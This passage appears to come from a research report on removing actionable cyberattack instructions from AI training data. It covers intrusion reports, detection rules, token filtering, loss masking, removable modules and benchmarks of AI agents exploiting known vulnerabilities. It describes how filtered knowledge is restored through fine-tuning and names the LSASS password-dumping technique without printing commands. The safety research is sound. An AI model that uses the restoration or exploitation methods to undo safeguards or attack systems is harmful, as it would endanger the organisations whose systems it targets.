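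Each procedure example also cites the report it summarises. *Semantic Ranking for Automated Adversarial Technique Annotation in Security Text* (2024) matched 1,180 of these summaries to passages in 662 source reports. A reader can follow the citation to find the missing detail, but a model trained only on the summary would not have access to it.

### What an intrusion report contains

An intrusion report typically starts with a summary of what happened, followed by a timeline and an account of the tools the intruders used. The technical sections may quote commands and logs, analyse the malware, and list indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Many reports also include detection rules that defenders can load into their systems.

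For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), Ryan, Noor and colleagues studied 83 reports from The DFIR Report, a site that publishes detailed analyses of intrusions. In these reports they found raw logs, firewall configurations, long lists of indicators and hex code (a file's contents written out as numbers and letters). They wanted sentences in ordinary English, so they treated this material as noise and, when a report had a "Case Summary", kept only that.

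This left 2,076 sentences, with an average of about 460 words per report. About 62% of the sentences described at least one ATT&CK technique. They often included program names, protocols and file paths, and sometimes fragments of commands. Almost all were short, but a few had up to 360 words, usually because they contained a list of commands or indicators.

One sentence that Ryan and colleagues consider typical describes a macro, a small program inside an office document, that installed a script. The script then started PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, to download another piece of malware. A reader learns three steps in order, but doesn't get the macro, the script or the download address. The sentence would get 2 points for its steps, none for commands and perhaps 1 for its target.

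Malware analysis is harder to score as a category. An analyst may write that a program records keystrokes and sends them to a server every hour, which describes the program without providing a copy of it. If the analyst includes recovered source code, a skilled reader might be able to reuse part of it. The first passage would get about 2 points and the second could get 5.

Indicators of compromise are very common and mostly harmless. In *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me*, Jang, Cui and colleagues (2024) counted seven kinds of non-linguistic text, including web addresses, file hashes and CVE numbers, in articles from 30 security sites for experts. They found about 27,500 per million words, compared with about 460 per million in C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages.

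A file hash is a fingerprint that identifies a malicious file. Nobody can rebuild the file from it, but someone with access to a malware collection could use it to look the file up. A web address could lead to live malware, so authors often "defang" addresses by changing the punctuation so that nobody opens one by accident. Of the seven kinds, CVE numbers probably raise a rubric score the most because they identify a vulnerable product, although a list of them contains no steps or commands.

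Jang and colleagues didn't count file paths or blocks of code, because they are hard to extract precisely. Ryan and colleagues mostly discarded the sections where long commands appear. The share of an average intrusion report that a reader could run is therefore unknown. A developer would have to measure it before predicting how many reports a filter would remove.

### What report sentences leave out

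Researchers have labelled sentences from threat reports to train software that recognises attackers' techniques. One example is the *Threat Report ATT&CK Mapper (TRAM)*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre connected to MITRE. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on TRAM, says an updated version of the project's training data has more than 4,000 labelled sentences from 150 reports and covers 50 techniques.

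The report sentences in TRAM's earlier data vary in how much detail they give. One entry that You and Park reproduce is a single word, the name of a Unix command. Another lists what a malicious script collected, including user names, email addresses, scheduled tasks and the antivirus software on the machine. This long, specific list would help a defender work out what the attackers learned, but it doesn't include the script or explain how to write it.

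Lekssays and colleagues found fragments such as "searches for specified files" in the same data, along with a complete Windows command that gives every user full access to a set of files. The command would get 3 points for executability and almost none for anything else, because it appears without any explanation of why the attacker ran it or what happened next. An administrator fixing a shared folder might run the same command.

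Longer passages from reports link more steps of an attack. In the data that Lekssays and colleagues used, passages taken directly from security companies' reports averaged 72 tokens and 1.84 technique labels, compared with 12 tokens and one label for procedure examples. One sentence describes a group called TeamTNT downloading cryptocurrency-mining scripts and running them through a remote connection. It maps to five techniques because it also gives the type of connection, the account and the location of the key used to log in. It leaves out the scripts themselves and the address they came from. An expert could probably write most of the missing command, but a novice would have trouble.

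Reports also omit much of the work that comes before the quoted commands. Ryan and colleagues found that the sentences they studied mostly described what intruders did after breaking in. Running commands and scripts accounted for 11.3% of the technique labels and remote services for 9.2%, but phishing, a common way to get in, accounted for only 2.7%. A reader without access to a network would learn relatively little about how to gain it.

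A sentence can also look vague when its paragraph is detailed. Nguyen, Šrndić and Neth (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation-based Matching Framework for Low-Resource Security Attack Pattern Recognition*, observe that reports tend to describe attackers' low-level actions without naming the techniques, and that a complex technique often takes more than one sentence to describe. For this reason, they labelled paragraphs. Scoring sentences separately is therefore even riskier than scoring the chunks of a long document separately.

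These differences affect how a developer should test a classifier. The system that Lekssays and colleagues built to identify techniques had an F1 of 91% on procedure examples but 50% on the report passages. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their sentences, and the best F1 was 0.22. None of these systems judged actionability, but the results suggest that a hazard classifier tested only on ATT&CK's summaries may do worse on reports.

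### A command or a whole sequence

A single quoted command is rarely a full attack. To steal passwords from Harrow Freight, an intruder has to get into the network, obtain administrator rights on a server and get past its security software. Then they have to copy the memory, extract the passwords and use them on another machine. The command in Version C performs only one of these steps.

A chronological log of everything the intruders typed is much closer to a walkthrough. It gives the order of the steps and may include a command that failed and what the intruders tried next. The reader would usually have to change the names of machines and accounts, so the commands might get 2 points for executability instead of 3. The log could get another 2 points for its steps, 2 for naming the products and 1 for recording the account's privileges, for a total of 7. Writing "the intruders then ran" before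 each command wouldn't make the sequence harder to follow.

How complete a command looks also depends on which attack the developer has in mind. One command may be most of what it takes to copy the passwords from a server where you are already an administrator, but the same command is a small part of stealing customer data from a company whose network you can't access.

It would be better to define attacks by the harm they cause, such as stealing a company's data or encrypting its servers, than by the narrower techniques in ATT&CK. ATT&CK divides intrusions into hundreds of techniques, which would make a convenient list, but if a developer scored every document against each one, many quoted commands would count as complete attacks. Defining attacks by harm would still catch the log but would give less weight to an isolated command.

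### When the detection rule contains the attack

Detection rules are the hardest part of a report to label, because a rule has to specify what it is looking for. Harrow Freight's security team might write this one after the attack:

> Alert if a server runs TOOL-NAME with OPTION-ONE or OPTION-TWO against PASSWORD-PROCESS.

Rearranging those words gives most of what an intruder would type. The options make the rule useful because administrators may run the same tool for harmless reasons, and the team doesn't want an alert every time. The options are also the part a novice would be least likely to guess.

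*Dump LSASS via procdump* is a real rule of this type from Splunk, whose software searches companies' logs. Its page includes the search a defender would run and a plain-English description that names the tool, the process it targets and the two options to look for. Removing only the code would therefore leave the important details in the prose.

WA SOC's *T1003.001*, a guide to the same technique from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, goes further by printing two complete attack commands as examples of what to look for. One contains a process number and a file name that appear to come from a particular intrusion, so a reader would have to adapt the command to use it elsewhere. These details can help a defender search for traces of that intrusion.

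Some detection rules leave out the attack command. MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) tells defenders to look for an abnormal process that gets full access to LSASS and then copies memory, creates a file or changes the registry. It lists the logs that record these events but no command. Defensive content changed more than anything else in the October 2025 version of ATT&CK, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025). By version 20, ATT&CK had 703 detection strategies for business networks and cloud services, nearly as many as its 706 techniques and sub-techniques for them.

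Detection rules based on behaviour can catch an intruder who uses an unfamiliar tool, but the security team has to work out what counts as "abnormal" on its own network, which takes time and expertise. A rule that names the exact command is easier to apply immediately, though an intruder can avoid it by using something else. If a filter removed every rule containing a command, the training data would still describe how attacks behave but would include fewer examples of the precise searches that defenders write.

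A page about a behavioural rule may still link to commands for carrying out an attack. Another Splunk page describes a rule that looks for suspicious access to a process and links to a test in Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small programs and commands that reproduce attack techniques. Defenders run these tests to check that their rules work. The Splunk page gives only the test's name and number, so a filter could let it through even though it would probably reject the page containing the test.

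### What a filter would keep

The outcome for most of these passages depends on the threshold. The table compares a strict filter, which removes passages that score at least 4 of the rubric's 12 points, with a looser one, which removes those that score at least 6. The totals are again illustrative.

| Passage | Total | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | 0 to 3 | Keep | Keep |
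| ATT&CK procedure example | 2 | Keep | Keep |
| Mitigation advice | 3 | Keep | Keep |
| Narrative summary without commands | 3 | Keep | Keep |
| Behavioural detection rule | 3 | Keep | Keep |
| Malware analysis | 2 to 5 | Remove if it includes much reusable code | Keep |
| Detection rule with the attack's tool and options | 4 to 5 | Remove | Keep |
| Single quoted command | 5 | Remove | Keep |
| ATT&CK description with commands | 7 | Remove | Remove |
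| Chronological log of commands | 7 | Remove | Remove |

Whether a filter removes text also depends on the length of the passage it scores. A narrative summary gets 3 points and a single command gets 5, so the looser filter keeps both when it scores them separately. Version C combines them and gets 6, so the looser filter would remove it, even though it adds to the command only a short account of the intrusion and some advice for defenders.

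If the strict filter were applied to whole reports, one detection rule that names the intruders' command would be enough to remove a report, including its timeline, indicators and account of what went wrong. Security companies write these rules to make their reports more useful to other defenders, so the filter would tend to delete the reports that defenders can most easily use.

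## Can the instructions be removed and the narrative kept?

A filter may reject a whole intrusion report over one quoted command, so a developer might prefer to edit the report. Developers already edit training text for privacy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a model's pretraining data. But most documents still make sense without their phone numbers, and phone numbers are easier to find than attack instructions.

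The developer has four options for a mixed document like Version C, the Harrow Freight report that quotes PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND. They can drop the document, delete the command, keep the command but exclude it from the training loss, or rewrite the passage in more general terms.

In the third option, loss masking, the developer leaves the command in the text but doesn't count the pretraining loss on its tokens. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. When the command's tokens are masked, the model still uses the command as context for predicting the words that follow, but training never directly teaches it to produce the command.

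### Version C under each treatment

**Dropping the report** is the simplest treatment, since the developer needs only one score per document. But the model then learns nothing from the report, not even the harmless facts that the intruders used a contractor's account and reached the booking system eleven minutes after running the command. These losses add up across a corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment that removed whole documents about biological threats. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the experiment's classifier had a precision of only 44% at 98% recall, and that filtering removed over 8% of the training data.

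**Deleting the command** would leave this:

> "The intruders logged in to the file server with a contractor's account. At 02:14 they ran [REMOVED], and eleven minutes later they entered the booking system with an administrator's password. Security teams should search their logs for this command."

The model can still learn about the account, the timing and the result. But the last sentence is an instruction for security teams to search for something the text no longer contains. The developer also has to find exactly where the command starts and ends, which is harder than scoring a document.

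**Masking the loss** requires the same precision but doesn't change the text. The model can learn that a command like this one comes shortly before the misuse of an administrator's password, and that defenders search for it. Ideally, the model would learn to recognise the command without learning to write it, but it may still pick up quite a lot about masked tokens from reading them in context.

**Rewriting the passage** might produce this:

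> "The intruders logged in to the file server with a contractor's account. At 02:14 they copied stored passwords from the server's memory, and eleven minutes later they entered the booking system with an administrator's password. Security teams should look for unfamiliar programs that read this memory."

On the four-part rubric, the original scores 6 points, 3 of them for the command. The rewritten version scores 3, so even the strict filter would keep it. It also reads naturally and explains what the command did. However, the original never mentioned the server's memory, so the rewriter had to know how the command works. If a language model did the rewriting and misunderstood the command, it would put a false statement into the training data. The developer would also have to pay to run the model on every flagged passage.

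### What a detection engineer loses

A detection engineer writes the rules that alert a security team to an attack. The engineer can write a rule for the exact command using the original report, but only a rule based on behaviour using the rewritten version.

Suppose antivirus software and other legitimate programs read the password memory on Harrow Freight's servers 400 times a month, while administrators run the exact command twice a month. A rule that detects the exact command would raise two false alarms a month. A rule based on the rewritten report would raise about 400 a month until the engineer worked out which programs to exclude, and a small security team might turn it off within a week.

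The engineer also can't test the rule by running the command on a practice server and checking that the alert appears. Nor can they search last year's logs for the same command to find out whether the intruders had been there before.

The developer edits only the training copy, so the engineer can still read the original report, paste it into a chat and ask the model for a rule. But the model has seen fewer commands alongside the rules that catch them, so it might choose the wrong options to search for, or have less to suggest when the engineer doesn't have a report to paste. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

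Attackers can also paste reports into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable to this even after developers remove knowledge from them, whether by filtering or by the method their paper proposes.

### Finding the tokens

Deletion and loss masking both need a label for every token. The most thorough test of such labels is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They targeted medical knowledge rather than cybersecurity, aiming for models that knew little medicine but still knew related subjects such as biology. They chose this stand-in because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

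They used a sparse autoencoder to label tokens. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates this list into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then approximately rebuilds the original list from them. Because few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something a person can describe, such as "references to health and medical information".

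Rathi and Radford labelled tokens in three steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 model. One Claude model described each feature, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
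3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just "catheter".

Rathi and Radford then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu. They trained it on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, half of them medical. The classifier needed context from both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. They therefore trained one small language model to process text from left to right and another from right to left, then fitted a linear classifier to their combined output. On web pages, its F1 was 0.894 against the autoencoder's labels, which were themselves somewhat noisy.

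### Removal, loss masking and the 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering, removal and loss masking, and compared both with document filtering and with no filtering. In removal, they replaced all medical tokens with the same placeholder and ignored the loss on the placeholders, so the model could neither read the tokens nor learn to predict them. In loss masking, they ignored the loss on the medical tokens but left them in the text, so the model could still read them.

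For one comparison, they trained 521-million-parameter models and varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering left a lower loss on biology than document filtering did, so it removed the same amount of medical ability with less damage to a neighbouring subject. Their document classifier had the better F1, at 0.941, but even a perfect document classifier has to discard the biology on a page along with the medicine.

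Removing tokens gave the largest model a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, meaning that an unfiltered model needs only one seven-thousandth of the training compute to reach the same loss on medical text. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering caused a slight drop in biology but none in more distant subjects. When writing answers to health questions, models trained with token filtering were at least ten times less correct than the baseline.

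Keeping the tokens readable had a drawback. Someone with a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of text. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text this took and compared it with the amount needed for a model whose developers had used a method called RMU to try to erase the knowledge after training.

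| Treatment | Medical text needed to restore the knowledge, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | 3 times |
| Removal | 13 times |

Removal was therefore about four times as resistant as loss masking. For Version C, masking would preserve more context for defensive work, but an attacker with the weights could probably undo it sooner.

Even so, a filtered model can sometimes catch up with little text. In *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in, the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. *DETER* also tests suppression, which trains the model not to predict medical text. Suppressing only the medical tokens harmed the model's grasp of biology less than suppressing whole documents, but it made the model easier to retrain. Noisy token labels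 may be part of the reason.

### From medical words to attack commands

Rathi and Radford's filter labeled individual tokens by topic, so it removed descriptions of diseases as well as instructions for treating them. An actionability filter would remove PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND but keep the rest of the Harrow Freight story, including what the intruders achieved. Because it would leave far more of the target subject in the data, there is no reason to expect a slowdown near 7,000-fold on cybersecurity text. The slowdown on the commands themselves could be large or small.

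The labelling method may not transfer easily either. A sparse autoencoder might well have a feature for command lines, but that feature would presumably respond as strongly to a harmless backup command as to one that steals passwords. Rathi and Radford expected harder subjects to lack suitable features, so they also tried coarser labels. They had a Claude model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the filters built from them still worked, although less well as models grew. A developer could therefore ask a large model which sentences the reference reader could carry out, then train a token classifier on the answers.

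That classifier would have to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold helped but removed more harmless text. Mistakes within a command are a particular problem. If the filter removes TOOL-NAME but leaves the options after it, a novice may be unable to use the command, but an expert may recognise the tool from its options.

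Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens about medicine rather than the tokens that make a model better at it. Data attribution tries to identify the second kind directly, by estimating how much each piece of training text changed a model's performance on a test. *Bergson* (2026) applies it to individual tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text related to biosecurity. Filtering tokens by their estimated influence raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering tokens at random. For cyber text, this method could show whether commands improve a model's attack ability more than the surrounding narrative does, but the developer would first need a good test of that ability.

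Rathi and Radford say that dual-use material is hard for this kind of filter to get right. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one.

### Rewriting what the filter would remove

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages on a large scale. They scored pages from 0 to 5 for harm and had a small Llama model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5, including pages about malware and hacking, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Maini and colleagues also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

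They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this data. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, they then fine-tuned each model on maths problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
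| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

The increase in the second row doesn't show that training on safe pages made the model better at causing harm. The test measured compliance, and a model can agree to help with an attack and then give useless instructions. This problem led Souly and colleagues to develop StrongREJECT. Maini and colleagues think the model complied more often because it had never seen unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it.

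Rathi and Radford found that removing a subject from the training data doesn't have to make refusals harder to teach. After refusal training, a model trained on data with medical tokens removed declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed did much worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. If so, the result may not apply to commands, since a developer would remove some commands and leave many similar ones in the data.

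Maini and colleagues' rewriting also has a different purpose from the edit to Version C. They wanted to preserve the essential facts and add ethical context, so a model following their approach might add a warning but keep PASSWORD-COPYING-COMMAND. To reduce actionability, the developer would have to tell the rewriter to replace every command, option and piece of code with a description of its purpose, and then check that none remain.

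The developer also has to choose how general the description should be. The crucial step in Version C could become any of these:

- "They used TOOL-NAME to copy passwords from the server's memory."
- "They copied passwords from the server's memory."
- "They stole passwords."

The first is about as detailed as an ATT&CK procedure example and names a tool that a defender can search for. The second lets a defender write a rule based on behaviour. The third is safe but no more useful to a detection engineer than a newspaper story. For most reports, the first seems the best compromise, because a tool's name adds little actionability for a novice and is often already public.

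### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

All these edits depend on a classifier finding the command. If the classifier misses a copy, the model trains on that copy as usual. Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which tolerates some misses by changing where the model stores what it learns.

One method reserves a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge. Training examples labeled "unwanted" can update only the reserved weights. When an example is known to be harmless, the method switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Examples without a clear label can update all the weights. After training, the method sets the reserved weights to zero.

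This works better than filtering when labels are missing because the reserved weights come to specialise in the unwanted subject, so an unlabelled example on that subject tends to update them more than the other weights. In one test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

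Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using article labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. SGTM removed more biology than a filter that dropped all biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also preserved more of those three subjects than the stricter filter did. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for the stricter filter and seven times as many as for RMU. These are small models and harmless subjects, and the researchers measured loss rather than the ability to do anything dangerous.

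Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a later method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add a separate module to a model for each sensitive subject, and can switch the modules on or off after training. One module was trained on cybersecurity papers from arXiv. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete.

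They also tested an 800-million-parameter model with half of the labels missing. With the relevant modules off, it had as much knowledge of the removed subjects as an ordinary model has 60% of the way through training. For a filtered model, the equivalent point was 85%. Turning off the modules therefore left clearly less knowledge than filtering did, but still a lot.

For Version C, a developer could split the report into passages and send only the passage containing the command to a removable module. Vetted detection engineers would use the model with the module on, and everyone else with it off. This fits the access levels OpenAI and Anthropic already have. However, Roland and colleagues separated whole subjects, and they warn that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap. A command overlaps heavily with a description of what it does, so that warning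 is relevant here.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) leave hazardous knowledge in the model's ordinary weights in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They put a marker before hazardous sentences and continue training an existing model on the marked text. Then they fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it isn't. Users never get the marker. On a test of hazardous biology, their main model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training reduced that average to 47.9%.

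Lee and colleagues report a similar advantage in cybersecurity. But their model refused 30% of harmless virology questions when it had to write out its answers, and detection engineers might face similar refusals. The method also assumes that attackers can't get the weights, because the model still contains the hazardous knowledge.

### A precedent from influenza research

In 2011 and 2012, biologists argued over whether to publish research without its instructions. Two groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had produced mutated H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended redacting both papers. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the board considered the methods sections too dangerous to publish.

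Under the plan, only selected scientists would get the full details, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. Redaction was hard to carry out because someone would have to decide who qualified and deliver the missing text to them. The journals *Nature* and *Science* agreed only in principle to redact the papers, on the condition that the US government develop a mechanism, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

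The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after both groups had revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. According to the NIH, the US health research agency that funded both studies, the board had considered clarifications in the manuscripts, unpublished data about the disease and security information. The board said this had changed its view of the risks and benefits, so the reversal doesn't show that redaction is always impractical.

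The split vote shows how hard it can be to label instructional text, since 18 experts had months to consider two papers and still disagreed about one of them. The journals' condition also applies to Version C. A developer who deletes the command still needs a way to provide it to defenders who need it, which could be a removable module or a separate model for vetted users.

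## Can a capable reader rebuild the attack from the description alone?

If we delete the password-copying command from Version C of the Harrow Freight story, readers still learn that the intruders ran something on a server to steal passwords. A novice can do little with that, but a penetration tester could probably type the missing command from memory, and a strong AI model might work it out. The main objection to labelling by actionability is that the score depends on who is reading.

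Most of the evidence below concerns software flaws rather than intrusions like this one, because researchers can test a rebuilt attack on a vulnerable copy of the software.

### What five experts could reproduce

In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) tested how well skilled people could reproduce software flaws from public reports. The study covered 368 memory errors in Linux software from 2001 to 2017, 291 with CVE numbers and 77 without. Such errors let an attacker crash a program or break into a system by tampering with the program's memory. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce each flaw. A crash counted as success, although crashing a program is well short of taking over a computer.

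In the first round, the analysts could use only the public reports and a set of default assumptions, such as an operating system from around the year of the report. In the second round, they could try anything on the flaws they had failed to reproduce.

| Information the analysts used | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| SecurityTracker, the least useful single website | 4 of 89 (4.5%) |
| OpenWall, the most useful single website | 67 of 153 (43.8%) |
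| The five most-cited websites together | 126 of 287 (43.9%) |
| Every reference, flaws with CVE numbers only | 182 of 291 (62.5%) |
| Every reference, all flaws | 202 of 368 (54.9%) |
| Every reference plus extensive debugging, all flaws | 353 of 368 (95.9%) |

Almost all the reports left something out. Even after the analysts combined every reference, installation details were missing for 95% of the flaws and configuration details for 88%. These gaps often didn't matter, because the analysts could fill them with default assumptions. Instructions for triggering the flaw mattered much more. They were missing for 7% of the flaws that the analysts reproduced in the first round and 50% of those they didn't.

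Mu and colleagues automatically recorded a first-round failure for all 43 flaws that lacked a proof-of-concept exploit, because they thought it was too difficult to infer one from a description. The first-round success rates therefore mostly measure whether experts could get someone else's code to run, and don't show whether they could have managed without it.

The second round is more informative, and in it missing details usually delayed the expert analysts but didn't stop them. Only 15 flaws remained unsolved, so the analysts must have reproduced at least 28 of the 43 that came without an exploit. When files were missing, they searched websites that the reports didn't cite or recreated the missing pieces, which sometimes took days or weeks. The whole round took 2,000 hours for 166 flaws, or about 12 hours each.

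The analysts worked out 68 of 74 missing or wrong trigger methods by reading reports on similar vulnerabilities, and repaired 31 of 38 faulty or missing exploits using example code from elsewhere. A filter that removed the code from one report but missed it in a dozen similar ones would therefore have done little to stop them. Removing such code consistently might have taken away their best source of hints.

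### GPT-4 with and without the description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison using AI agents in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Their results are now dated, but the design is still useful. They gave 10 models the same tools and asked them to exploit 15 known flaws in websites and other open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. The other nine models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the descriptions.

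By the earlier formula, these descriptions added 80 percentage points for GPT-4 and nothing for GPT-3.5. A developer who chose GPT-3.5 as the reference reader would have labelled all of them harmless.

The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it identified the correct flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them.

The 80-point difference probably overstates how much the descriptions helped. GPT-4 had five tries at each flaw and succeeded on only 40% of tries. The agent could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found more than the CVE description, possibly including published exploit code. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the conclusions that same month and noted that the dataset was small. With 15 flaws, one success changes the result by almost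 seven points.

### CyberGym's ladder of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. An agent gets a project's source code and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The agent gets more information at each of the test's four levels. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all four.

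| Level | Information besides the source code | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.5% |
| 1 | A short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The description and a record of where the program crashed | Much higher than at level 1 |
| 3 | All of the above, the fix and the repaired source code | Much higher than at level 1 |

The descriptions are short, with a median of 24 words, but they still almost tripled GPT-4.1's success rate. Because that rate started so low, their actionability was only about 0.06.

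At level 1, the best result in the original experiments was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. Scores have since risen. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, gives 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. According to depthfirst, several companies now claim more than 90%, and small differences between the top scores mean little because problems with the benchmark cause some of the remaining failures.

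So the best models can now trigger most of these flaws when given the source code and a description of a couple of dozen words. This strongly supports the objection, but an attacker often won't have the source code, and crashing a program doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the system.

The new scores also don't show how much the descriptions help, because companies mostly publish results for level 1. A model that scores 85% there might score 20% at level 0, which would make the description highly actionable, or 80%, which would mean the description added almost nothing.

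Some models might have succeeded because they had already read about the flaws in training. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models they checked. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but the second figure is based on eight successes, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

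### CVE-Bench without a description

*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests agents on 40 flaws in web applications, giving them either a description of the flaw or only a general statement of the task. In the original experiments, which used GPT-4o by default, the best success rates were 25% with the description and 13% without it.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% without descriptions. The model had to probe the applications remotely and couldn't read their source code. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble setting up the others, but the model would have scored about 77% even if it had failed all six. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, scored 87%.

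| Agent's model and test | Without description | With description | Actionability of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Fang and colleagues' 15 flaws | 7% | 87% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 3.5% | 9.4% | 0.06 |
| Best 2025 results, CVE-Bench | 13% | 25% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 34 CVE-Bench tasks | 90% | Not reported | At most 0.10 |

The rows show that an actionability score can be low for opposite reasons. GPT-4.1 usually failed on CyberGym even with a description, while GPT-5.3-Codex hardly needed one. The rows can't be read as a trend because they differ in the flaws and the number of attempts. The last row is an upper limit because no model can score above 100%.

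OpenAI interprets its result cautiously because its experts consider the CVE-Bench flaws relatively straightforward and web applications are only one kind of target. A model that does well on CVE-Bench might still be unable to break into a well-defended company.

### From a patch to a working exploit

A software maker's fix can reveal more than a description, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Researchers have also tried to automate turning a CVE entry into a tested exploit, as in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). By 2026 the strongest AI models could often turn a patch into code that takes control of a system.

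In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows. For Firefox, the models received the code change, the name of the affected component, a severity rating, and working copies of the software from before and after the fix. They didn't receive the security advisory or the original reporter's demonstration. For Windows, they had the public advisory but no source code.

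| Model and target | Crashes | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Firefox | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8, Firefox | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Opus 4.8, Windows | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

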